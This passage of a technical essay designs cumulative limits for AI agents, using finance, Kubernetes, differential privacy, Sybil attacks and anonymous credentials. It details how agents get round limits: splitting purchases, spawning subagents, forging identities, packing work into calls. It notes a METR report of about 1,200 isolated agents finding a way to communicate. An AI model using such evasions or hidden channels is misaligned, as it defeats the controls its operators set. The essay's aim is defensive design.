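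AMLA states that, under either test, meeting a criterion does not by itself make transactions linked, and that transactions can be linked without meeting any of the criteria. This flexibility makes the rule harder to evade but also harder to apply. In *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026), the European Banking Federation complained of legal and operational uncertainty and asked for the criteria to serve as risk indicators, not automatic triggers. AMLA's wording already partly meets that request. But businesses must "at least take into account" the listed criteria, so they need systems to check them, and two careful businesses could still reach different answers about the same payments.

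AMLA finalised the standard on 1 October 2026 and sent it to the European Commission, according to Dillon Eustace's *Final Reports On RTS Submitted To The European Commission By AMLA* (2026). It becomes binding only after the Commission adopts it and the EU publishes it, and would then apply six months after entering into force. Football clubs and football agents, which the regulation also covers, have until 10 July 2029 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AMLA Finalises Three Sets Of Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026). The criteria described here come from the February draft, which AMLA opened for comment before finalising the standard.

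### What carries over to agents

The aggregation rule, which adds together transactions made "by or on behalf of" the same person, suits agents well. All of a company's subagents and sessions buy on its behalf, so their purchases belong in one running total. The word "by" suggests also keeping a total for each agent. If one purchasing agent works for several companies, its total could reveal a fault that each company's total is too small to show.

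An agent system can also drop the knowledge condition. A bank must accept that some depositors hide whom they act for, but the software that places a company's orders can refuse any request that doesn't identify the principal. If it also keeps all purchases in one record, it has the information it needs to add up each principal's purchases. Without a single record, one part of the system can lack information that another part has recorded, as happened at Knight Capital.

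The rule's gaps carry over as well, since an agent can use a second payment provider or wait until the next day. In banking, the structuring offence covers those gaps. It can apply across every bank and any number of days because it requires proof of purpose, which excludes innocent depositors. A software rule that applied as broadly without testing purpose would block too much legitimate work to be useful. If the company refused any series of purchases that added up to more than its $500 cap, over any period, the subagent buying thirty $40 items for thirty desks would have to stop after the twelfth, at $480.

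To test purpose instead, the software would have to decide before each payment whether the agent was dividing a larger purchase to avoid the cap. US prosecutors make that judgment months or years later, with witnesses and documents, and the IRS made it badly when it relied on the pattern of deposits. An agent's purchases can fall just below $500 because the monitors the company likes cost $480. Software that suspended the agent for this would repeat the IRS's mistake on a small scale. Statistical detection can still help choose which purchases a person should review.

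The threat of five years in prison can deter a person from splitting a deposit. A company can likewise threaten to dismiss an employee who tells an agent to split purchases, so a written ban is worth having. But neither the threat nor the ban can deter an agent that repeats an order because a confirmation got lost, so the software still has to refuse the payment.

The largest difference from an agent's spending limit is that the $10,000 threshold triggers a report but doesn't block the transaction. A bank can therefore add up the day's cash after closing and file within 15 days. A spending limit needs an accurate total before the money leaves, even when several subagents request payments at the same moment. The market access rule that Knight broke is a closer model in this respect, because it requires brokers to block orders that exceed limits before they reach the market.

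Errors also do more harm when a limit blocks an action than when it only triggers a report. An unnecessary currency report takes some of the bank's time but doesn't stop the deposit, whereas an unnecessary refusal stops a purchase that the company wanted. A reporting threshold can therefore be as low as $1,000, as it is near the Mexican border, where a ban on cash transactions above that amount would close legitimate businesses. A company can likewise have its software notify a manager when the day's purchases reach $1,500 and refuse any purchase that would take the total past $2,000.

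A bank can also report transactions that have already happened. When the caterer makes her second $8,000 deposit of the day, both deposits become reportable, and the bank loses nothing by having accepted the first. Software that enforces a spending cap, however, can refuse only purchases that haven't happened yet. Suppose an agent buys a $1,200 server as three $400 parts, and the software links them under a rule like AMLA's criterion for payments toward the same purchase. The second part would bring the linked total to $800, so the software refuses it under the $500 cap, but the company has already spent $400 on a server it can't complete. To avoid this, the software needs the total cost of the purchase before it approves the first part.

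## Choosing what to add up

US banks add up dollars of cash, which works because two $5,000 deposits put the same amount in the bank as one $10,000 deposit. An agent may send emails, read records and restart servers, so the builder of a cumulative limit has to decide how much each action counts toward it. A poor choice lets the agent lower its total by splitting its work or by packing more into each action.

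### The charge as a function of size

Let f(x) be the charge for an action of size x, where x might be a number of dollars or database rows. Suppose an agent can do a job in one action of size x + y or in two actions of sizes x and y. The charge is f(x + y) for the single action and f(x) + f(y) for the pair.

A charge f is subadditive if f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y) for all positive x and y. Splitting a job into any number of pieces then never lowers the total charge, because the split can be made by dividing one piece in two at a time. A charge is superadditive if f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y) for all positive x and y, and then merging two actions into one never lowers the total.

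A charge that is neutral to both splitting and merging must satisfy both inequalities, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). If charges are never negative, only a proportional charge, f(x) = ax, does this. For money, which comes in whole cents, splitting a payment of n cents into n payments of one cent must leave the total charge unchanged, so f(n) = n × f(1), which is ax with a = f(1). For sizes that need not be whole numbers, such as hours of computing time, the same argument gives f(x) = ax for every fraction. A larger action can't have a smaller charge, since f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) ≥ f(x). Any other size lies between fractions just above and just below it, so its charge must also be ax.

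A per-action cap of c also fits this scheme, as a charge that is zero up to c and infinite above it. This charge is superadditive, so merging actions never lowers the total, but splitting one can lower it from infinity to zero. The table compares four charges for the company with the $500 cap when it spends $1,200 in three ways.

| Charge | One $1,200 order | Three $400 orders | Thirty $40 orders |
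|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action cap of $500 | Infinite (refused) | 0 | 0 |
| Count of orders, f(x) = 1 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| $20 fee plus the price, f(x) = 20 + x | $1,220 | $1,260 | $1,800 |
| The price, f(x) = x | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The company can keep its per-purchase cap and also count the price of each purchase toward a daily limit of $2,000. An agent that buys a $1,200 server as three parts still gets around the cap, but it uses up $1,200 of the daily limit.

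Economists have found a similar result for dividing money among people whose claims exceed what is available, as in a bankruptcy. Among the family of rules that *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) studies, only proportional division prevents claimants from gaining by either splitting or merging claims. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for another family. Suppose a bankrupt firm owes two creditors $100 each and divides its last $100 equally. If one creditor splits their claim into two of $50, equal division among the three claims gives that creditor $66.67 instead of $50. The inequality that prevents gains from splitting claims would prevent gains from merging actions under a limit, and vice versa, because a claimant wants a larger award and an agent benefits from a smaller charge.

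### Packing more into each call

A count of calls is subadditive, so splitting work across more calls uses up the limit faster. But an agent can get more done within the limit by packing more work into each call.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a count like this to test how well language models divide a budget among six problems. In one version, an agent runs commands on a computer. A command that compiles code, runs a program, searches text or does arithmetic counts as one action, however many of these operations it contains. An agent could compile a program, run it on fifty test cases and sort the results in a single action. Writing a file doesn't count. The software blocks any command that touches several problems at once so that it can track which problem each action serves. This also prevents an agent from packing work on all six into one command.

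The model's reasoning in its own messages doesn't count as an action either. At the tightest setting, Claude Opus 4.8 could take only one counted action in each mathematics contest, but it solved an average of 4.46 of the six problems. Each command could serve only one problem, so the model probably solved most of them without a counted action. The rule suits a benchmark that measures how a model allocates its actions. An operator who used the same count to limit computing costs would miss much of the model's work.

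One remedy is to count the operations inside each call. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets Claude write a script that calls a tool many times. In its example, one script looks up 20 employees to check whether they have kept to their budgets. Anthropic counts each tool call from a script separately toward its rate limits, so this script would use 20 calls. A developer can do the same, because the script pauses at each call while the developer's own software carries it out. But counting tool calls doesn't help if one call can do many things, such as sending an email to a list of 500 addresses.

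### A fixed fee for each action

No charge can penalize both splitting and merging, because if two small actions add more to the total than one large one, merging them lowers the total. A builder who is more worried about splitting can add a fixed amount b to a charge proportional to the action's size x, giving f(x) = b + ax. Splitting one action into n pieces then adds (n − 1) × b to the total.

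The fee affects legitimate small purchases most. With the $20 fee in the table, buying the server in three parts adds only $40 to its charge, which may be too little to deter an agent from splitting the order to avoid the $500 cap. But the subagent that buys thirty $40 items for thirty desks is charged $600 in fees. A higher fee would deter splitting more but could also stop ordinary work. At $50 per order, each $40 item uses $90 of the allowance, so the subagent has to stop after 22 items.

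If one seller stocks everything, the subagent can reduce the fees by combining items. Twelve items cost $480, which is within the cap, so three orders would cover all thirty desks for $1,260, including fees. If the items come from thirty sellers, the subagent can't combine them.

A fixed fee makes more sense when each action has a real fixed cost, such as delivery. Agents have a similar cost because, as *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains, the model rereads the whole conversation on each new turn in which it calls a tool. Among runs with conversations of similar length, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. An agent that needs several files can request them all in one turn and pay for only one reading. A limit on computing costs should include this charge per turn, because packing requests into fewer turns then saves the operator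 money. The saving depends on the task. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn involved only one or two tool calls in sequence, Anthropic found that calling tools from scripts cost about 8 per cent more.

### Units for different kinds of action

A proportional charge treats split and combined work the same only in the unit it counts. If software charges one unit per email against a limit, ten emails use ten times as much of the limit as one, but an email to 500 people uses the same amount as an email to one person. The builder has to find a unit that rises with the harm or cost the limit is meant to contain.

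| Action | What to count | What a count of calls misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | The amount in one currency, including tax, delivery and fees | A $5 payment and a $500 payment count the same |
| Sending messages | Each recipient of each message | One email can go to every customer |
| Reading records | Each record returned | One query can export a whole table |
| Deleting data | Each row or file removed | One command can empty a table |

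Even these units must be counted carefully. A mailing list may have one address and 2,000 members, so the software has to look up the membership before it counts a message against the limit. Deleting a customer's row may automatically delete that customer's orders as well, and the count should include them. The software often can't determine how many rows a command will affect until the command runs, so it may have to count an estimate first.

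What to add up also depends on the limit's purpose. An agent that reads an unchanged customer record ten times learns no more about the customer than it did the first time. A limit on disclosure can therefore count only the first reading, but a limit on the database's workload should count all ten. A record that contains only a name reveals less than a full medical history, so if an agent can choose how many fields to read, a limit on disclosure should count fields or give sensitive ones more weight.

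Setting a separate limit for each kind of action is usually safer than converting them all into one score. If the company gave its agent 2,000 points a day and deducted one for each dollar spent or customer emailed, the agent could email 2,000 customers on a day when it bought nothing.

### Gross and net totals

A gross total adds up every purchase and ignores refunds, while a net total subtracts them. Suppose a subagent buys a $500 desk, returns it for a full refund and buys another for $500. The gross total is $1,000, but the net total is $500, which is what the company spent. Under a gross limit, a subagent that returned many faulty goods could run out of allowance even though the company had spent very little.

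A net total lets an agent use the same allowance repeatedly. Suppose the seller charges a $50 restocking fee on each returned $500 desk. If the software credits the full $500, the total returns to zero after every return, and the agent can keep buying and returning desks with no limit on the company's losses. If the software credits only the $450 the company received, the total rises by $50 each time, and under a $2,000 limit the software refuses the 32nd purchase. By then the agent has ordered $15,500 of desks and lost the company $1,550. The software should credit a refund only when the money arrives, since a seller may not pay a refund it promised.

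A net total can also make a large risk look small. Knight Capital's unwanted positions, about $3.5 billion bought and $3.15 billion sold, come to $350 million net but $6.65 billion gross. Its loss of more than $460 million exceeded the net figure. The two sides were in different stocks, so a gain on one did not have to cancel a loss on the other. The US currency report avoids netting by totaling cash in and cash out separately.

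A company can limit both totals. With a net limit of $2,000 and a gross limit of $5,000, the software would refuse the eleventh desk. Some actions have no equivalent of a refund. An agent can't take back an email that a customer has read, so the software should never subtract it from the net total. It might subtract a deletion, but only after someone has restored the data and checked it.

Builders must also decide whether failed actions count toward a limit. Wang and colleagues count a command even if it ends in an error or times out. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes an agent that may make up to 60 submissions to a program that predicts protein structures, counting only those that succeed. Repeated failures would never use up that allowance, but the agent is also limited to 600 language model calls while it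 explores.

The better rule depends on what a failed action uses up. A failed computation still uses computer time, but a declined payment spends no money. A payment that gets no reply may still have gone through, though, as with the repeated orders for the $400 chair. The software should keep counting that payment toward the limit until it confirms that no money left the account.

### Limiting how much is down at once

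Some harms depend on timing more than on the total. An agent that restarts ten servers one after another may cause no outage, but if it restarts all ten together, the service goes down. The total is ten restarts in both cases, so the builder should limit how many servers are down at once.

Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, runs copies of an application in units called pods. The application's owner can set a disruption budget, which Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* describes as a way to limit how many disruptions the application experiences at once. The budget applies to voluntary disruptions, such as removing pods from a machine for maintenance.

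The owner sets either a maximum number of unavailable pods or a minimum number of available ones. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. PodDisruptionBudget* explains that, under a maximum, Kubernetes allows an eviction (the removal of a pod) only if the number of unavailable pods would stay within the limit. An evicted pod counts toward that limit until its replacement is running, and then Kubernetes can evict another.

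In a Kubernetes example, a web front end keeps at least 90 per cent of its pods available, so one of ten could be down. A database with five copies might need a majority of three to keep working, so its owner could allow two to be down. For an application with a single copy, the owner can set the maximum number unavailable to zero, which blocks every voluntary eviction until the operator has consulted the owner.

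Unplanned failures also count against the budget, although Kubernetes can't block them. According to *Kubernetes PodDisruptionBudgets*, a guide to the feature, if a crash has left too few healthy pods, Kubernetes blocks further evictions until replacements are running. The guide also warns that deleting a pod directly bypasses the budget, because Kubernetes checks it only for requests made through its eviction interface. An agent with permission to delete pods directly could therefore take down all ten, so the operator should let it use only the eviction interface.

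A disruption budget does not cap the number of restarts in a day. An agent stuck in a loop could keep restarting pods one at a time, so an operator may want a daily count as well.

### Adding up disclosure

Disclosure is harder to count, because two answers that are harmless separately can reveal something private together. Suppose an agent can ask a payroll database for totals but not for individual salaries. It asks for the total pay of all 50 employees, then for the total of everyone except the director. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives the director's salary.

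Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit this kind of disclosure by adding random noise to answers. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A query M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A positive δ allows a small departure from that bound. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually requires more noise. Differential privacy protects statistics, not exact records, so the builder still has to count any individual files an agent reads. It also doesn't measure harm that comes only from what several actions mean together, such as separate emails that together reveal a planned merger.

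Each query uses up some privacy, and composition theorems bound the total loss. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) describes two earlier bounds. One of them, basic composition, adds up the parameters, so k queries that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. For 100 queries with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the total ε is 10.

Advanced composition gives a smaller total ε in exchange for a small extra allowance, δ′. The total δ becomes kδ + δ′, and the total ε becomes:

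total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

With 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the first term is about 1.05 and the second about 4.80, for a total of about 5.85. The second term grows with the square root of the number of queries because the noise makes some answers point toward a person's presence in the database and others away from it, and much of this evidence cancels out. For fewer than 29 of these queries, the formula gives a larger total than basic composition, so the builder can calculate both and use the smaller.

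Because ε is an exponent, the improvement from 10 to 5.85 is a large one. At ε = 10, one person's data could change the probability of a set of answers by a factor of about 22,000. At ε = 5.85 the factor is about 350, which is still a weak guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues then found the exact bound for repeated queries with the same parameters. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) summarises later work that gives tighter results when the queries meet further conditions.

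Advanced composition lets an analyst choose each query after seeing earlier answers, but the analyst must fix the privacy parameters in advance. An agent may not know by then how many queries it needs or how precise each answer must be. Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). A privacy odometer tracks how much privacy the queries have used so far, without a preset limit. A privacy filter starts with a limit and stops the analyst before any query that would exceed it.

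A filter for basic composition simply keeps a running sum of ε and δ. As *DDUO* (2021) notes, choosing the parameters along the way costs nothing extra under this rule. The first filters for advanced composition gave slightly worse bounds than the theorem itself. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, built one that matches advanced composition. If every query has δ = 0, it allows the next query only if, with that query included,

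√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½Σε² ≤ target ε

Here δ is the allowance for the whole series, and Σε² is the sum of the squares of the queries' ε values. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and an overall δ of 10⁻⁵, Σε² is 1 and the left side is about 5.30. This is lower than 5.85 because Whitehouse and colleagues use a tighter version of the advanced formula, not because the analyst chose the queries along the way.

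The filter adds the square of each query's ε to its running total, so the amount added is superadditive. One query at ε = 0.2 adds 0.04, while two at ε = 0.1 add 0.02 in total. Splitting therefore adds less to the total, but the builder need not prevent it, because the two noisier queries have a smaller effect on the filter's privacy bound.

Suppose an agent works under this filter with a target of 5.30. It makes 50 exploratory queries at ε = 0.1, which bring Σε² to 0.5. After seeing the answers, it decides it needs one precise figure and makes a query at ε = 0.5 to get it, which adds 0.25. It can then make 25 more queries at ε = 0.1 before the filter blocks the next one. The agent ends with 76 answers instead of 100, with the same privacy guarantee.

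## Choosing whose actions count together

When a subagent at the company with the $500 cap buys a chair, the software adds the price to a running total. It finds the right total by a key, an identifier attached to the request, such as a session number or an employee's name. Purchases with the same key share one limit, and each new key starts a new total at zero.

If the company applies its $2,000 daily limit to each subagent separately, the four subagents can spend $8,000 a day, even though every counter is accurate. The total can go higher if the main agent starts a new subagent whenever an old one has used up its allowance. The most they can spend in a day is $2,000 times the number of subagents that run that day, even if they don't all run at once.

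### Six possible keys

On a busier day, two employees each open three sessions, and each session has four subagents that do the buying. The company has three API keys, which are secret codes its software sends to identify the company to a service. The limit is $2,000 a day in every row of the table.

| Key | Most the company can spend in a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or subagent | $48,000 | Starting another subagent adds $2,000 |
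| Session | $12,000 | Opening another session adds $2,000 |
| API key | $6,000 | Anyone who can create a key can create an allowance |
| User (here, an employee) | $4,000 | The total grows with the staff |
| Organisation | $2,000 | One faulty subagent can use up everyone's allowance |
| Beneficiary or target (here, a seller) | $2,000 at each seller | Buying from another seller adds $2,000 |

The last key catches cases the others miss, though it looks weak as a spending limit. If twelve subagents each email the same customer once, each subagent's count is one, but the customer gets twelve emails. Or suppose a larger company allows each employee's agents $2,000 a day, and an attacker tricks the agents of ten employees into paying $1,500 each to one bank account. No employee's total passes the limit, but a total kept for that account reaches $15,000. The phrase "by or on behalf of" in the US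 cash rule likewise calls for more than one total.

A builder can group purchases by several keys at once, such as organisation, agent and seller. The software adds each purchase to every total it belongs to, and refuses the purchase if any total would exceed its limit. The organisation's limit caps overall spending, and the narrower limits stop one agent from spending the whole budget or one seller from receiving it.

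Among model providers, Anthropic uses a key broader than the subagent for Claude Code, whose subagents share the main conversation's usage limits.

### Budget scopes in Cloudflare's AI Gateway

Cloudflare's AI Gateway passes a company's requests on to language model providers and estimates the cost of each. According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits* documentation, last updated on 30 September 2026, a customer can set a dollar budget and choose which requests count toward it by model, provider, or any label attached to the requests, such as an `agent_id`.

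If the customer splits a rule by `agent_id`, each agent gets its own budget. If the customer filters by `agent_id`, the rule covers only one named agent. With neither setting, all requests through the gateway share one budget.

A company that wants to limit its spending on models to $50 a day could set a $50 limit under any of these rules. Its four subagents can spend $50 in total if they share the budget, but $200 if each has its own. Cloudflare also lets customers split budgets by two labels at once, so that each combination of agent and model has a separate budget. With three models available, the same four subagents could spend $600, and a subagent that had used up its budget for one model could switch to another.

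The key is also only as reliable as whatever sets it. If a company puts the gateway behind Cloudflare Access, a login service, each request automatically carries an authenticated user ID. Otherwise, the company's own software supplies the ID. An agent that can edit that software or set the ID itself can use a new ID for every request and never run out of budget.

Per-user budgets can also miss programs that run unattended. These programs often identify themselves with a service token instead of a person's login, and Cloudflare does not attach a user ID to those requests. A second rule with no labels can cover them, because the gateway checks all applicable rules and blocks a request if any one of them is over budget.

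### What an identity costs

A limit of L per identity becomes a limit of kL for anyone who holds k identities. This usually happens by accident inside a company, but on a public service it is deliberate, and how often people do it depends on the price of an identity.

Suppose a service gives each account 100 free requests a day, and each request is worth 1 cent to an attacker. Opening an account requires a phone number, which costs 50 cents. Even if the service closes the account after one day, the attacker has spent 50 cents to get $1 of requests. In general, k accounts that each last d days earn the attacker

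profit = k × (d × L × v − p)

where v is the value of one request and p is the price of an account. If the amount in brackets is positive, each extra account pays for itself, so the attacker has no reason to stop at any particular k. To make one-day accounts unprofitable, the service would have to cut the allowance below 50 requests a day. If false accounts survived for 30 days, it would have to allow only one request a day. A service that finds false accounts quickly can therefore be more generous to honest users.

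Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a Microsoft Research paper, gave this way of beating a limit its name. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central server. Such a system might keep a file on five computers so that it survives if four fail. If one machine poses as all five, there is only one copy. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

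A computer can limit forged identities on its own, but not eliminate them, by requiring each identity to solve a different computational puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest machine the system admits can still solve 100 puzzles and keep 100 identities. The puzzles must also go out simultaneously. If identities can prove themselves one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and collect any number. A main agent gets around a per-subagent limit in the same way when it replaces its subagents one by one.

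Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with three identities can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's resources and the coordination among the other computers.

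Some systems depend on such an authority without saying so. CFS, a storage system that Douceur discusses, identified each computer partly by its internet address, so it relied on the bodies that allocate addresses. A proposed change to those addresses, intended to protect privacy, would have removed much of the protection this gave. A limit tied to a phone number or email address also depends on the provider, and it weakens if the provider starts giving away numbers or addresses.

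Douceur's result is encouraging for a company that limits its own agents, because the software that starts the subagents can act as the central authority and record which employee and session each one belongs to. A public service has no such record of its customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that rival AI companies made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account.

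### Rules that false names cannot beat

Auction theory has a formal version of what the builder wants. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding honestly under a single name, whatever the others do.

They show how a well-known auction design fails this test. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, the goods go to the bidders who together declare the highest value for them, and each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because that winner took part. Suppose two items are for sale. Alice values each at $7 and the pair at $14, while Bob wants only the pair and values it at $12. If Alice bids under her own name, she wins both items and pays $12, the value Bob loses.

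Now Alice bids $7 for one item under her own name and $7 for the other under a false one. Both bids win. Without the first bid, Bob would have won the pair, and the other bidders would have had $12 of value. With it, they have only the $7 from the second bid. Alice therefore pays the difference, $5, for the first item, and by the same calculation $5 for the second. She gets the same two items for $10.

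Yokoo and colleagues also proved that no auction for combinations of goods can be false-name-proof and always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. Both are possible in some simpler cases, such as an auction of identical items in which each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) gives a condition that identifies exactly which rules for allocating goods can be false-name-proof. The condition is called subadditivity, which is also the name of the condition under which splitting an action never lowers its charge.

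A spending limit is false-name-proof if a principal cannot spend more by using several identities than by using one. A limit of $2,000 per subagent fails this test because a company with n subagents can spend $2,000 × n. A single $2,000 limit for the whole company passes, as long as the software can trace every identity to the company.

Even with a fixed total, the way the money is divided can reward false names. Suppose the company splits its $2,000 equally among open sessions, and ten employees have one session each, so each gets $200. If one employee opens two more, that employee has three of the twelve sessions and gets $500, while the other nine get about $167 each. Dividing the money equally among employees would remove the advantage.

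A false-name-proof rule can still fail when separate agents cooperate, because false names are only a restricted form of collusion, as Yokoo and colleagues treat them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, discovered that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate (METR, 2026). An operator should therefore keep a combined total for all the agents it runs, including those with unrelated tasks.

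### Linking an agent to its principal

A website can't look up who started an agent that visits it, so the agent has to provide evidence. With Web Bot Auth, a system of cryptographic signatures, an agent can prove which AI platform operates it. The signature also stops other software from impersonating a crawler that identifies itself honestly, and Cloudflare distinguishes this use from private rate limits for individual clients. But the signature identifies only the platform, so a site that used it for rate limiting would count all of the platform's users together.

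*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, explains when a single limit for a whole platform is inadequate. A platform may have many subscribers, only a few of whom visit a given site. A limit large enough for the whole platform would barely restrain one abusive subscriber, so the site needs a limit for each agent.

A delegation credential is more specific because it is a signed statement that a principal has authorised an agent to act. A seller that verifies it can keep one total for that principal, whichever subagent makes the request. The credential identifies the principal but, like the AIP protocol's budget field, does not keep the total. It also does not prove that the principal has only one account, and a person with two accounts can delegate from both.

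Delegation also raises a privacy objection. If a person's agent shows the same credential to a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a job board, those sites can combine their records. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) rejects extending Web Bot Auth to identify individual users for this reason, calling the privacy risk unacceptable. The objection is weak when a company's agent buys office furniture, because the seller needs a name for the invoice and the company needs an audit trail. It is much stronger when a private person's agent reads web pages that anyone could otherwise visit anonymously.

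Anonymous credentials are meant to satisfy both sides by letting a site enforce a limit on each user without learning who the user is. The table compares them with the two methods above.

| Method | What it proves to the site | What it reveals | What the site can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform signature | A certain platform operates the agent | The platform | All of the platform's users together |
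| Delegation credential | A certain principal authorised the agent | The principal, on every visit | Each principal |
| Privacy Pass token | An issuer approved this token and the site has not seen it before | Nothing that links it to a user | Requests, through the number of tokens each user gets |
| Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) | The user is within a fixed number of requests | Nothing that links one request to another | Each user's requests at that site |
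| Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) | The user has enough credit left | Nothing that links one payment of credit to another | Each user's credit, with different charges for different requests |

### How anonymous credentials count without names

Privacy Pass is the oldest of the three anonymous systems. The user's software generates a random number and disguises it mathematically. An issuer signs the disguised number, and the software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. The number and signature form a token, which the user submits to a website. The website checks the signature and refuses any number it has already received. To limit an agent, its AI platform could let each user obtain, say, 100 tokens an hour.

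Cloudflare found this too rigid for agents. Issuing a thousand tokens takes about 500 kilobytes of extra traffic, and a site that detects an attack can refuse one request but can't cancel the user's remaining tokens. A user also can't safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare token numbers and link the visits.

With ARC, the issuer grants one credential that the user can present up to N times. According to the abstract of a March 2026 draft (IETF, 2026), a site can't link any presentation to another or to when the issuer created the credential. The user can make many requests at once, which suits an agent with parallel subagents. But N applies to each site separately, so a user with N = 100 who visits 50 sites can make 5,000 requests. The privacy guarantee prevents the sites from adding them up.

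ACT stores a balance instead. As Cloudflare describes it, the user proves that the balance is large enough without revealing it, and shows a one-time number so that the site can reject reused credentials. The site subtracts the amount spent and returns a new credential with the lower balance and a new one-time number. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) lets users spend part of their credit at a time, so the site can deduct more credit for a request that uses more of its resources.

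A site can also cut off an abusive user by not returning a new credential. But the user has to finish one request before starting the next, so four subagents that share an ACT have to take turns. If each subagent gets its own credential with the full balance, together they can use up to four times the limit.

Cloudflare proposed combining the two. A user would enter a site with an ARC that can be used once on that site. The site would then issue an ACT and deduct from its balance for each request, taking more for suspicious requests than for ordinary ones.

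The IETF working group on Privacy Pass stopped work on ARC, one part of that plan, on 22 July 2026, according to the document history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had not found an attractive version with post-quantum unlinkability, which would prevent even a future quantum computer from linking a user's requests.

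*Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains that existing Privacy Pass tokens already have this property. A quantum computer could forge new tokens, but it could not use stored records to work out who had used the old ones, because the disguise on each number hides it perfectly. Protection against forgery can wait until quantum computers exist, but privacy protection is needed now because someone can record today's traffic and analyse it later.

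The IETF's draft on anonymous bots used ARC in its worked-out version, although it allows for others. ACT was still an individual proposal, not a working group document, when Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) revised *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* in February. A builder who needs a limit now can't rely on either as a finished standard.

Anonymity also rules out some defences. The IETF draft says it does not support lists of banned agents or audits of a bot's behaviour, because both require an identity. A company therefore has good reason to use named credentials for its own purchasing agents. If someone questions a payment, the company has to be able to find out which agent made it and for whom.

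### Finding something scarce behind each identity

Anonymous credentials limit a person only if that person can't collect hundreds of them. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) starts from this requirement and describes a design that Mozilla began sketching with Cloudflare, Chrome and others in May 2026. The design relies on something that an honest user already has and an attacker can't easily copy, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account.

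A site that knows a user has one of these can act as an Anchor and give the user's browser Endorsements. The browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential from a Moderator, which manages rate limits for one or more websites. When the browser presents the Credential at those websites, the Moderator can raise or lower the Credential's hidden balance in response to the user's behaviour. Sites that use the same Moderator can share a limit, so abuse at one of them reduces access at all of them.

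The Moderator learns only that an Endorsement came from some Anchor it trusts, not which one, so it has to give every newcomer the same initial access. Mozilla expects it to set that access for the weakest Anchor it accepts. In the formula for the attacker's profit, p is the price of the cheapest Endorsement the Moderator accepts. A Moderator that accepts both paid subscriptions and free email accounts has to plan for attackers with free email accounts.

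Mozilla describes two ways for an agent to take part. It can carry its user's Credentials, so the two share one allowance and the user answers for what the agent does. Or the agent's operator can become an Anchor and vouch for its agents. A person who uses agents from three operators could then get three extra allowances, unless the operators or the Moderator find a way to prevent it.

Limits can also be tied to devices. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, require proof from the hardware that a person is using an approved device. This makes a strong limit because a device costs much more than an email address. Mozilla objects that it would let manufacturers decide which software can use the web and would exclude people who can't afford the hardware. PACT doesn't depend on device makers but is much less developed, and Mozilla acknowledges that the whole system still needs rigorous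 privacy and security analysis.

### When unrelated users share a limit

Combining too many people under one key causes the opposite error. Websites often limit requests by internet address, and a VPN, which hides a user's own address, can send hundreds of customers' requests through the same one. If 500 people share an address with a limit of 100 requests an hour, each can make one request every five hours on average. One heavy user can lock out the other 499. According to Mozilla, such limits block many VPN users.

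Agents make this more common. Cloudflare expects more traffic to come from a small range of addresses belonging to AI platforms, sent by agents running the same software on the same kind of hardware. A site then can't easily tell the agents apart, and blocking a platform because of one attacker also blocks its legitimate users, such as people ordering a pizza.

Within a company, too, the subagent that keeps reordering the $400 chair could use up a shared $2,000 limit and leave the other three with nothing to spend. Adding a limit of $800 per subagent would stop it after two chairs and leave $1,200 for the others.

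If the key is too narrow, the company may lose money it can't recover, whereas a key that is too broad delays purchases until someone raises the limit or the next day begins. A company that is unsure which to use for payments should therefore start with the broad key and add narrower limits inside it. A public website may reasonably choose the narrow key, because a few extra page views do it little harm and blocking one can lose it a customer.

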